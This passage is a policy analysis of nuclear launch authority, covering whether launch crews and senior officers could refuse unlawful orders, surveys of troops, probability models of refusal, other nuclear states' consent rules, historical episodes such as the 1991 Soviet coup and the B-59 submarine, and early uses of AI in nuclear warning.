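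A missile crew would rarely be able to recognize an unlawful order, since the codes in the message show only where it came from. The same strike might be lawful as a response to an attack and criminal without one, and the crew can't tell from the message which it is. Knight-Boyle concludes that officers in underground bunkers would have no basis for judging whether an order was lawful and would have to trust that their superiors had done so.

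The officers' knowledge of outside events would help them only a little in judging a launch order. They might find the order credible if they had been following a worsening war in the news. An order that came without any visible crisis might alarm them, but a surprise attack would also come without one. They could not wait to find out whether an attack was under way, because missiles already launched would arrive within half an hour.

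The penalties also favor obedience. Refusing an order that turns out to be lawful is a serious crime, but an officer who obeys an unlawful order has a good defense if he could not have recognized that it was unlawful. The crew's ignorance therefore makes it hard to identify good grounds for refusing and reduces the legal risk of obeying.

Even talking about the duty to disobey can be risky. On 18 November 2025, a group of senators and representatives, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, took part in a video stressing the importance of refusing unlawful orders. According to the *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the president accused them of sedition, and the Department of Defense announced an investigation of one of the senators. A young officer who followed that dispute might well hesitate to repeat Hering's question.

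### The crew as a component

US Strategic Command measures the reliability of launch crews much as it measures the reliability of missiles. Its instruction SI 526-01, dated June 2020, governs how the armed services test their nuclear systems. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained parts of the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes its definition of the reliability of "command and control procedures", which is the chance that a valid emergency action message reaches the crews and that they then "perform all necessary actions" to use the weapon as ordered. The measurement runs from when the message is sent to when the weapon is released, and the crew must decode and authenticate the order and unlock the weapon within a time limit.

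By this definition, a refusal is a fault. The score falls if the weapon goes unused because static garbles the message, an officer misreads a code, or an officer understands the order and declines to take part. The definition requires the message to be valid in form and origin, and makes no exception for an order that is authentic but criminal.

The services get their data from tests and exercises. Where feasible, a test flight begins with an exercise message to the crew. The Air Force also runs simulated launches twice a year, in which crews go through the whole procedure, including turning their keys, but no missile fires. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) requires testers to use typical personnel as far as possible, so the results reflect the deployed force. The command passes reliability figures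 from its tests to Strategic Command for war planning.

The measured values are secret. To show why they matter, Hayes imagines a missile that works 90 percent of the time and a crew that receives and acts on a valid order 85 percent of the time. Together they would succeed only 76.5 percent of the time. Strategic Command nevertheless leaves the crew's reliability out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target, and requires the figure only for spotting deficiencies and trends. Hayes argues that this may give commanders false confidence in their plans and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. He also thinks the tests provide more information about communication links than about the organizations and people who use them.

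Even if the government published the figures from simulated launches, they probably wouldn't reveal how many officers would refuse a real order. The tests can identify crews that are slow or careless, but a crew in a simulation knows that nobody will die, so an officer who would refuse a real order has no reason to refuse a simulated one.

### What service members say they would do

Surveys have asked service members directly whether they would refuse orders, though none of those described here was limited to nuclear crews. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports a poll of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel by the university's Human Security Lab and YouGov. The poll ran from 9 to 23 June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear facilities. Asked what they would do if ordered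 to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city, 44 percent said they would comply, 42 percent said they would refuse and 14 percent chose "other". The margin of error was 4.3 points, so neither of the larger groups was clearly ahead.

Many of those who chose "other" said their answer would depend on whether an enemy had used a nuclear weapon first or whether they trusted the president's motives. Others said they would ask for more information, protest up the chain of command, resign or desert, and one said they would "become violently ill".

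The lab's survey of 818 active-duty troops that same month found more willingness to obey. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order, but 69 percent of those who went straight to the question about dropping a nuclear bomb on a city said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Thinking briefly about the law seems to have changed the answer of about one person in eight. This is encouraging for efforts to train officers to recognize illegal orders, but it also shows how unstable the answers are, and a launch crew would have no such reminder before turning its keys.

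The people in these surveys also differ from launch crews. In a similar 2024 poll by Human Security Lab, 47 percent of the military respondents were 65 or older (*Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality*, 2024), while most launch officers are in their twenties. The reliability program also screens launch officers for a positive attitude to nuclear duty, so they are probably less inclined to refuse than other troops their age.

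The survey question makes refusal easier than it would be in a bunker. Respondents are told that the target is a civilian city, which a crew would not learn from its message. They also have time to think and face no punishment.

People may also think a strike is wrong and still take part in it. UMass Amherst reports that 83 percent of respondents in the 2024 poll said another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal, and that the military-trained group broadly shared this view. If the same proportion of the June 2025 sample held that view, at least a quarter of the sample believed such a strike should be illegal but would have taken part anyway.

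War could weaken objections further. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) finds that people opposed to nuclear weapons become more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rise. Someone appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians may support it if the alternative is an attack that would kill millions. A crew that receives a launch order during a war may already be making that comparison.

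Real refusals could also be more common than the surveys suggest. Some people who tell a pollster they would obey might find that they could not turn the key. Surveys can't rule this out, and history doesn't help much, since the best-known Soviet officers who held back were not facing an authenticated order from the top. The lab's director, Charli Carpenter, calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

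### Five launch centers and two votes

Nobody knows how many officers would refuse, so it helps to calculate the outcome at different refusal rates. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centers with two officers in each, and its missiles launch if at least two centers vote for it. The calculation assumes that an authentic order reaches all five centers and that each officer refuses with probability r, independently of the other nine. It leaves out the inhibit command and the airborne launch system for now.

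A center votes only if both its officers turn their keys, which happens with probability c = (1 − r)². The launch fails if no center votes or if exactly one does. The chance that no center votes is (1 − c)⁵. The chance that exactly one votes is 5c(1 − c)⁴, because any of the five could be the one. The chance that the officers stop the launch is therefore:

(1 − c)⁵ + 5c(1 − c)⁴

If each officer has a 10 percent chance of refusing, a center votes to launch 81 percent of the time, and the officers stop the launch only about 0.6 percent of the time. If each officer's chance of refusing is 30 percent, they stop it about 20 percent of the time, and if it is 50 percent, about 63 percent of the time. For an even chance of stopping the launch, about 44 percent of officers would have to be willing to refuse.

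If launch officers behaved like the active-duty troops in the survey who went straight to the question about bombing a city, 31 percent might not obey, and they would have about a 22 percent chance of stopping a launch. If they behaved like the troops who had first thought about unlawful orders, their chance of stopping it would be 50 percent. If selection had left only one officer in ninety willing to refuse, as in the earlier hypothetical screening example, the chance would be about one in a million.

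If nobody has ordered a launch but each officer would turn his key anyway with probability 0.01, both officers in a given center would do so one time in 10,000. Two given centers would both vote one time in 100 million. There are ten ways to choose two centers from five, so the chance that at least two would vote is about one in ten million. This assumes that the officers already have the codes they need, which in practice they would not.

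The same ten people are an excellent safeguard against an unauthorized launch but usually a poor one against an authorized launch, because most officers' willingness to launch depends on whether they have been ordered to. The voting rule alone doesn't explain the difference. A launch takes four willing officers, two in each of two centers, and as few as four unwilling officers can prevent one if each is in a different center. Almost nobody wants to launch without an order, so a conspirator would have to find three other people who do. Once an order arrives, almost everyone is ready to launch, and an officer who wants to prevent it needs others to refuse too.

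To stop a launch, the officers who refuse must also be spread across enough crews. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch could go ahead even if six officers refused. If the six made up three complete crews, the other two crews could still supply the two votes needed. A second refusal within a crew has no effect because the first has already withheld that crew's vote.

Adding officers can make refusal less likely to stop a launch. If each officer had a 10 percent chance of refusing, a single officer who controlled the whole squadron would stop the launch 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for the ten officers. The ten do better only if each officer's chance of refusing is above roughly 40 percent. Nobody proposes giving one officer control, because the risk of a launch without an order would be far greater.

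### Relaxing the assumptions

The officers would probably not decide independently. Two people in a small bunker, with a few minutes to act, would influence each other. A willing officer might win over an unwilling partner half the time, or all ten officers might react identically because they have had the same training and heard the same news. An aircraft in the airborne launch system could also supply one of the two votes if it had gained access to the missiles. The table gives the chance that the launch is stopped in each case.

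| | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, two ground votes needed | 0.6% | 20% | 63% |
| Willing officers win over half of reluctant partners | 0.05% | 3% | 19% |
| An aircraft supplies one vote | 0.02% | 3% | 24% |
| All ten officers decide alike | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Persuasion within a crew makes a large difference because it removes the refusers' main advantage, that either officer can withhold the crew's vote. Persuasion could instead favor refusal if reluctant officers were more persuasive, but the willing officer would be backed by the order, the training and the legal presumption that orders are lawful.

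When refusal is rare, it is more likely to succeed if the crews react alike. If something about the situation convinced every crew that the order was insane, all ten might refuse, even though each would almost certainly have obeyed on another day. But the crews can see so little that it is hard to know what would convince them all, and their training gives them a shared habit of carrying out the order. Shared reactions also weaken the protection against an unauthorized launch, because a common grievance could lead several officers to join one.

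Besides withholding its vote, a crew could use the inhibit command to try to block a launch. But several willing centers can reportedly override one that tries to block an authorized launch, so the command would matter most if many crews objected, and the launch would then already be short of votes. A lone vote might also take effect once the one-vote timer ran out, if nobody inhibited it. The launch would then fail only if all five centers withheld their votes, and the odds would be the same as when an aircraft supplies one of the votes.

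This all applies to a single squadron, and the Air Force has nine. Even if each officer independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that no squadron would launch is less than 2 percent. On average, more than a third of the squadrons would fire. Partial refusal would reduce the size of a large strike and might save many lives, but it would not prevent a nuclear war.

A refusal seems more likely to stop a launch on a submarine. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch requires four people aboard: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If any of the four could block it and each had a 10 percent chance of refusing, they would stop the launch 34 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for the missile squadron. The squadron's figure is lower because it can launch without three of its five centers. But the captain might be able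 to replace a junior officer who refused, and the order could go to another boat. If a second crew of four could carry out the same strike, the chance that both crews would block it falls to about 12 percent.

The United States has spare launch centers, aircraft and submarines so that it can still retaliate after an enemy destroys much of its arsenal. If two of five launch centers can carry out an order after bombs destroy the other three, they can also carry it out when the other three crews refuse. Making refusal more effective would therefore sacrifice some of the force's ability to survive an attack, unless the system could distinguish a destroyed center from one whose crew objected.

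### Refusal higher up

The people between the president and the crews are better placed to stop a launch, because there are fewer of them and the order must go through them before it is sent to the whole force. Suppose that three people at a command center must all cooperate to send it, and that each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. They would stop it 27 percent of the time, which is more often than the ten missile officers would if each of them had a 30 percent chance of refusing.

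The senior staff would also know more. Knight-Boyle argues that only the officers at the command center that receives the order, and probably the head of Strategic Command, could judge whether it was lawful. They could see on the warning system whether missiles were on their way, and they might have spoken to the president or to someone else who had. Their chance of refusing should therefore depend much more on the circumstances than a crew's would. Suppose each of the three had a 50 percent chance of refusing if the president ordered a strike without any apparent reason, and a 5 percent chance during a war in which he could make a plausible case for it. They would stop the first order about 88 percent of the time and the second about 14 percent.

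Officers in the command center can delay an order as well as refuse it. If the officer in charge asks for an explanation and calls in the defense secretary, nothing goes out in the meantime, and he has not yet disobeyed anyone. Some troops in the surveys said they would seek clarification or protest up the chain. Those tactics would be quite effective in the command center but nearly useless in a launch center, where other crews will vote to launch without a crew that stalls.

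Refusal could also spread more easily at the top. The Conversation cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead into cases in which troops disobeyed illegal orders. She found that when some disobeyed, it became easier for others to do the same, and that refusers were most effective when they acted openly. Senior officers on a conference call would hear one another object, while a missile crew underground might not learn that anyone else had refused until it was too late.

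But this level has backups too. If the Pentagon's command center could not function, an E-4B aircraft could take over its work, and the E-6B backs up Strategic Command's operations center and can send launch orders itself. These aircraft are meant for use if an attack destroys the ground centers, and it is unclear how easily a president could turn to one if the officers at the Pentagon refused. The president could also dismiss an officer and give the order to a successor. If a second team of three could send the order, and everyone decided independently, the chance of stopping the launch would fall from 27 percent to 7 percent when each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing. It would fall much less, from 88 percent to 77 percent, when each has a 50 percent chance. Senior staff could therefore be a real obstacle to an order most of them found insane, but not to one only a few of them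 opposed.

Senior officers also disagree about when to refuse. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine the officers at a command center simply carrying out an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible. Admiral Scott Swift gave a different impression in July 2017, when he commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Asked at a conference whether he would launch a nuclear attack on China if President Trump ordered it, he said yes and described this as a matter of civilian control of the military. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) objected that obeying an obviously illegal order is illegal. The question was hypothetical, however, and Swift may have assumed that the order would be lawful.

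Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* reports a survey of lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents at US war colleges, most of them from the Army. Just over 87 percent believed that top officers could sometimes disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order from civilian leaders, which goes well beyond the legal duty to refuse criminal orders. If these officers acted on that belief after promotion, a president would find it harder to start a reckless but arguably lawful nuclear war. But they might also refuse an order that an elected president was right to give, and a president who knew their views could promote someone else.

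## Do other nuclear states require more people to agree?

Some nuclear-armed states involve more people in the decision to use nuclear weapons than the United States does, at least officially. In Pakistan a committee decides, in India a council of ministers does, and a Russian president may need two other officials to send his order. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compared all nine nuclear-armed states and found that every one except North Korea claims to have a two-person rule.

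The claim that other nuclear states require more people to agree can mean several things. Two people may have to act together physically, for instance by each entering part of a code. An official may have to verify an order before it goes out. Missiles and warheads may also have separate chains of command, each with its own orders. None of these necessarily restrains a leader, because the officials involved may have no right to refuse a genuine order.

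The table gives the declared or reported procedures in six states. Most of it describes the position in early 2019.

| State | Who must consent at the top | Who must act below | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president; perhaps also the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff | General Staff, then pairs of launch officers | Official texts on the president; specialists' accounts of the rest |
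| Britain | The prime minister | Two authenticators, then pairs down to the submarine | Official statements, historians and former officials |
| France | The president | A senior military aide, with a separate chain to verify the order | Law on the president; testimony about the aide |
| China | The Central Military Commission, probably in effect its chairman | At least two officers at several steps | Official papers on the commission; outside analysts on the rest |
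| India | The prime minister, through a council of ministers | Probably the national security adviser, then two or more people at each level | Official doctrine; former officers and analysts |
| Pakistan | A committee under the prime minister | Two people, at some points three | A statute and officials' statements; new laws in 2025 and 2026 |

### Russia's three briefcases

Russia's 2014 military doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. He can authorize a strike through the Cheget, a portable terminal in a briefcase. The defense minister also has one, and by most accounts so does the chief of the General Staff. Russian Life (2025), relaying an investigation by the Russian outlet Dossier Center, reports that officers from a special communications unit accompany all three men at all times.

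Nobody can launch a missile with a Cheget alone. The leaders use it to send their permission to the General Staff, which holds the launch codes and sends the launch order to the forces. At least until the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the forces had to send two different codes. At the end of the chain, two duty officers must act simultaneously.

Specialists disagree about whether the Russian president needs the other two briefcase holders. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, wrote in 2003 that the three men "together prepare the authorization". According to Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, before 1991 the president and the defense minister each sent a code, and the chief of the General Staff combined these and added his own. Sandboxx's *Why Russia has 3 nuclear footballs* presents a similar procedure as current and concludes that Putin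 can't start a nuclear strike by himself. Coffee or Die, another popular account, implies that approval from any one of the three is enough.

Korda (2020), in *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, takes a middle position. Neither the constitution nor the doctrine makes the minister or the general a nuclear decision-maker, so he thinks their briefcases more likely serve to pass the president's order down the chain, though the order might not get through without them. His reading fits the official texts best. The two popular accounts contradict each other. Yarynich and Blair are better authorities, but much of what they described was the Soviet system.

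The risks depend heavily on whether all three men must agree or any one of them can act alone. Suppose each independently had a one-in-100 chance of wanting a needless strike during a crisis, and a one-in-ten chance of being dead or out of reach after an attack. If all three had to agree, the chance of a needless strike would be one in a million, but Russia would be unable to retaliate 27 percent of the time. If any one could act alone, the chance of a needless strike would be about 3 percent, and the chance that Russia would be unable to retaliate would be one in 1,000. However, the president chooses the other two, so their judgment is unlikely to be independent of his.

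On 25 January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway set off a false alarm on all three briefcases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. President Boris Yeltsin held an emergency teleconference with his advisers while the three holders followed the rocket's flight, and nobody ordered a launch. So the holders may well consult one another, but it is unknown whether the minister or the general could have stopped Yeltsin if he had wanted to strike.

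Formal authority may also differ from real power. From 2008 to 2012, Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia and Putin was prime minister. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether Medvedev could have used nuclear weapons without Putin's approval, and there is no public answer. Officially, Putin had no part in the decision. RealClearWorld's *Is Russia in Control of Her Nukes?* (2010) notes that the prime minister had no nuclear briefcase, although he would take over if the president became incapacitated.

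Russia also keeps some warheads apart from the forces that would use them. The 12th Main Directorate, which answers directly to the defense minister, handles these warheads and would have to hand them over before some land-based and air-launched weapons could be used. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether the handover requires a separate order or whether the launch authorization covers it. A separate order would give the directorate's officers a chance to stall, but only over warheads still in their custody, which excludes those already on long-range missiles on alert.

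### The coup of August 1991

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power while President Mikhail Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros, in Crimea. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translates testimony, later published by the plotters' prosecutors, about what happened to Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, the Cheget.

Nine General Staff officers had come to Foros to operate the briefcase and its communications in shifts of three. Those on duty worked in a guesthouse about 100 meters from Gorbachev's house. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, their equipment signaled a breakdown and their television went blank. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who led the shift, could still reach a local government exchange by radio telephone, but the operators there said they had no connection to anyone.

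General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters, then sent for Kirillov and told him that the communications center should be off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. Kirillov tried his direct line to the president and found it dead. When he asked the KGB general in charge of the leaders' bodyguards what was going on, the general told him it was none of his business.

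The next morning Kirillov's superior in Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. He had already heard on the radio that an "Emergency Committee" had taken over, and he guessed that the rock slide was a cover story. At 8:30 the General Staff ordered him to bring the briefcase and its operators back. Guards at Foros turned away the relief shift, who learned of the coup only when a border guard officer lent them a radio. By 2 p.m. the duty officers had left Gorbachev's residence with their equipment. That evening they flew to Moscow in his plane, with the briefcase's memory erased.

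Gorbachev could no longer authorize a strike, and the plotters may not have been able to either. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, who each joined or supported the plot, had their own briefcases. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow deactivated both after Gorbachev's briefcase disappeared. Vice President Gennady Yanaev claimed the presidency. A lawful successor would have received a backup briefcase, but there is no evidence that Yanaev did.

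The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force, which had the long-range nuclear weapons, doubted that the coup would succeed. Citing "well-informed sources", Tsypkin reports that they agreed to prevent the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. In a 2011 book review quoted on the blog Vukutu, R. W. Johnson credits General Maksimov of the rocket forces with making the pact. The air force commander's memoirs support the account of the three men's doubts, but the evidence for the agreement is thinner, and after the coup failed, all three had an obvious reason to say they had opposed it. There is no evidence that the plotters tested the agreement by trying to order a launch.

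Witnesses disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could still have retaliated. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorization. If he was right, the supposed need for three men to agree had at least one exception.

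Outside experts were divided too. *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) quoted several who thought the command system had been at risk, though the newspaper printed a correction to the story the next day. Other American analysts thought Soviet controls had held and in some cases tightened. Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about the matter in Moscow on 2 September, and Gorbachev's answer did not reassure him, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

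Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to take over the arsenal, and that the weakness was political. The KGB controlled the president's telephones, and the General Staff officers gave way out of long habit. If the commanders did agree to ignore the plotters, they were resisting men with a doubtful right to command, whereas refusing Gorbachev would have been mutiny. Their agreement would therefore be better evidence that subordinates can stop a usurper than that they would stop a lawful leader.

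### Arkhipov and the B-59 torpedo

Four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships dropped small explosive charges as signals while trying to force one of the submarines, B-59, to the surface. In a text that Daily Kos (2003) reproduced, Vadim Orlov, the submarine's radio intelligence officer, compared the charges to "sledgehammers on a metal barrel".

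Orlov later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo and declared that they would die but sink the Americans. In Orlov's recollection, which the National Security Archive published in English, Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer.

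Krepon (2010) gives the best-known version, in which the three officers voted, two for firing and Arkhipov against, but he warns that oral history is only as reliable as people's memories. According to The Past's *Cuban missile crisis how one man saved the world from nuclear war*, B-59 needed three officers to agree, while the other three submarines needed only two. If so, B-59 had the extra veto because Arkhipov happened to be aboard.

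Captain Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines and did not witness the events on B-59, gave a different account in 2012. He said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. US aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby, and Savitsky thought the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

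Arkhipov said much less. In a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive published in English, he described Savitsky as blinded and shocked, and suggested that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed he was at war. He did not mention his own part, and referred to nuclear weapons only when quoting the headline of an article he disliked. He wanted to protect the navy's reputation, which may explain his silence. A December 1962 report on the mission, which he probably drafted, does not mention the incident.

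Other evidence is mixed. Peace News compares Orlov's story with those of two other B-59 officers and finds that in all three, Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied underwater and then changed his mind. But some fellow submarine commanders did not believe he would have given such an order, according to Wikiwand's *Soviet submarine B-59*. The official Soviet debriefings were still secret when National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) described the exact details as controversial.

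Savitsky probably came close to using the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped dissuade him. The formal vote is much more doubtful, because neither Orlov's recollection nor Ketov's account describes one. The rules are also unclear. The text on Daily Kos mentions orders that allowed the torpedo's use if an attack holed the submarine's hull, which could have given the captain authority in advance.

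Whichever version is right, Arkhipov restrained a local commander rather than defying Moscow, where nobody had ordered the torpedo's use. He was unusually well placed to do so. He held the same rank as Savitsky and was senior to him, and in Ketov's account he could see that the Americans weren't attacking.

Stanislav Petrov, another Soviet officer often credited with averting a nuclear war, was on duty at a satellite warning center in September 1983 when its computers reported five American missiles on their way. He judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. His judgment mattered because leaders might have acted on the warning, but he was not on a launch crew and did not refuse an order.

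### Britain and France

Only the British prime minister can authorize the use of Britain's nuclear weapons. Cold War plans described the decision as a collective one by senior ministers, but the prime minister could act on the government's behalf. The historian Peter Hennessy has suggested that the chief of the defence staff must add his own codes. Lewis and Tertrais report that former officials vigorously dispute this, and they agree with the officials.

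The British prime minister needs one civilian and one military official to authenticate a launch order. Two officers authenticate it again at the navy's operations room in Northwood, and two people do so at each later stage. Aboard the submarine, the executive officer and the weapons officer check the message. The captain and the executive officer then open the safe that holds the codes and the firing trigger.

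British submarines have no PALs, so a crew can launch without a code from outside. The Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that such locks were "not relevant" because so many people had to act together. Protection against a conspiracy aboard therefore depends on the crew, as it did on American missile submarines until the 1990s.

The missing lock doesn't affect whether a crew could refuse a valid order, but the size of the force affects what a refusal would achieve. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, so a captain who refused might stop the only strike available that day. An American president could turn to other submarines, bombers or missile squadrons.

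Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to every missile submarine commander, to guide him if an attack has destroyed the government. Past options included retaliating, holding fire, placing the submarine under allied command, and letting the commander use his own judgment. In that last case, he would have no superior to overrule him, but he would still need his crew to launch.

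In France the president decides, with no formal duty to consult anyone. Key witnesses have suggested that the head of his personal military staff authenticates the order with a second code. French law is good evidence of the president's authority, but the second code is known only from testimony. A "security chain", separate from the officers who carry out the order, verifies that the order comes from a legitimate authority and that the forces do exactly what the president ordered. It includes a special police unit that reports to the defense minister's office. The chain is a strong safeguard against officers who might act without orders or alter them, but it is not meant to restrain the president.

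### China and India

Chinese defense papers place the nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission. In 2019, Lewis and Tertrais described the commission as a seven-member body with Xi Jinping as its only civilian, and thought the decision to use nuclear weapons would probably be his alone. One scholar believes that the Communist Party's top committee must approve nuclear use in principle, but China has published no voting rule.

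Most information about the lower levels of China's system comes from outside researchers. John Lewis and Xue Litai describe a system in which a launch automatically aborts if any step breaks the verification rules, and several steps need at least two authorized officers. Gregory Kulacki claims that missiles and warheads are under different commands and that each needs its own order. If he is right, a launch requires cooperation between organizations as well as between individuals.

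Two practices could weaken China's checks on a nuclear launch. In exercises, higher headquarters send orders directly to the lowest units, bypassing officers who might otherwise delay or question them. China also gets less protection from storing warheads separately as it relies more on submarines, which can't patrol as a nuclear deterrent with their warheads ashore.

In India, only the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorize nuclear use. But the armed forces' 2017 doctrine leaves the ultimate decision "solely with the prime minister". The council's other ministers may therefore deliberate without having a veto. The political scientist Vipin Narang suggests that the prime minister may be unable to release the weapons without the national security adviser, who connects the political leadership with the nuclear forces. If so, the adviser has a chance to object, though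 no published rule gives him the right to refuse.

India used to keep its warheads with civilian agencies until an order came, so the armed forces could not use them alone. The 2017 doctrine puts all warheads and delivery systems under the Strategic Forces Command. If the doctrine describes actual practice, India has given up a check that involved separate organizations. A former head of the command has said that release requires more than one person at every level, but outsiders can't confirm this.

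### Pakistan's committee and its army

Pakistan has the most collective procedure on paper. Its National Command Authority, which the prime minister has chaired since 2009, includes a committee that decides on nuclear use. Officials have said the committee would seek consensus but could decide by majority vote. Lewis and Tertrais counted five civilians and the four top military officers on it, plus the general who headed the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal. They thought the military would make the real decision but would want the civilians to share responsibility.

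At lower levels, Pakistan uses a two-person rule and, at some points, a three-person rule. One former official says that the code to enable a weapon is divided among three people. Another former official's account suggests that moving warheads takes two people and using them takes three.

Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division screens the people who work with the arsenal. Officials describe a reliability program for military personnel and a similar one for civilian scientists. Intelligence agencies examine candidates' finances, families, and political and religious views, and repeat the checks later. Screeners look especially for extremist sympathies, since an insider might help a militant group obtain a weapon or nuclear material. Most public information about the screening comes from the officials responsible for it, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

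The army's formal role has grown since November 2025, when a constitutional amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) warned that he would have full command over the Strategic Plans Division. The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026) reported that the prime minister appointed General Aamer Raza as the first head of a new National Strategic Command on 24 July 2026. Raza reports through the army's chain of command, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency.

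On 20 August the National Assembly passed an amendment to the National Command Authority Act and a law defining the powers of Munir's new post. The cabinet had approved both that same morning, according to *পাকিস্তানের সামরিক কমান্ডে বড় রদবদল, নেপথ্যে কী?* (2026), the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin's version of an Al Jazeera report.

Commentators disagree about how far authority has moved. Indian Defense News' *Pakistan's National Strategic Command Places Nuclear Control Under Asim Munir* (2026) claims that the prime minister now has only an informational role. The Quint's *General Aamer Raza's Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026), written before the August vote, says that the authority headed by the prime minister still decides on nuclear use. Asia Times dismisses the new command as "organizational housekeeping". Rickenstorf's *Munir Consolidates Control Through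 Pakistan's New Defence Laws* (2026) finds that the August laws strengthened Munir's authority over the strategic command. Even if the committee keeps its legal role, its civilian members now face a military under a single leader, who also recommends the officer in charge of the nuclear forces.

### Written consent and unwritten refusal

A formal consent rule makes refusing much easier. If a launch needs a second person's code, it can't go ahead until he supplies it, and he breaks no rule by withholding it. Without such a rule, he has to disobey an order to refuse, and his superior may find someone else to carry it out. The sources do not show whether Arkhipov had the right to withhold consent or simply persuaded his captain.

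The rule still depends on the independence of the people it names. If the Soviet system worked as Blair described, supporters of the coup in August 1991 held two of the three codes and lacked only the president's. The rule would then have protected the country from usurpers, but less well from a president whose minister and general were loyal to him.

Requiring several people to agree may weaken deterrence less than defenders of a single decision-maker fear. Lewis and Tertrais find little evidence that adversaries consider collective systems less credible, and suggest that all nuclear-armed states might adopt some form of deliberation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that most situations would leave time to include several decision-makers. But no Indian or Pakistani council has had to decide on a nuclear strike, so nobody knows whether its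 members would vote against a determined prime minister or army chief.

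## Which of these jobs are machines taking over?

Machines already do most of the work of detecting a missile attack, and all of it once a missile has left its silo. In between, people judge the warning, advise the leader, send the order, check it and turn the keys. Militaries are starting to use AI mainly for warning and planning, and no public evidence shows that any nuclear-armed state lets AI decide whether to launch. Several governments have promised to leave that decision to humans, but they could keep most of these promises with only one person left in the process.

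### Warning and advice

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people and systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to crews. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that discussion of AI in NC3 has concentrated on warning, targeting and decision support. Warning is the most automated of these today, though officers still judge whether an attack is real. AI could sift more data faster, which might give a leader more time to think.

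Several nuclear-armed states have explored using AI for early warning, but they disclose little about it. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 about AI in Britain's nuclear command, control and communications, the Ministry of Defence said only that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. China appears to be building a layered network of warning radars and satellites. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and efforts by China or other states to gain the ability to launch before enemy warheads land.

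The pressure to automate is greatest where warning times are shortest. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan's decision-making committee could not meet in that time. Su and colleagues think Pakistan has a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI.

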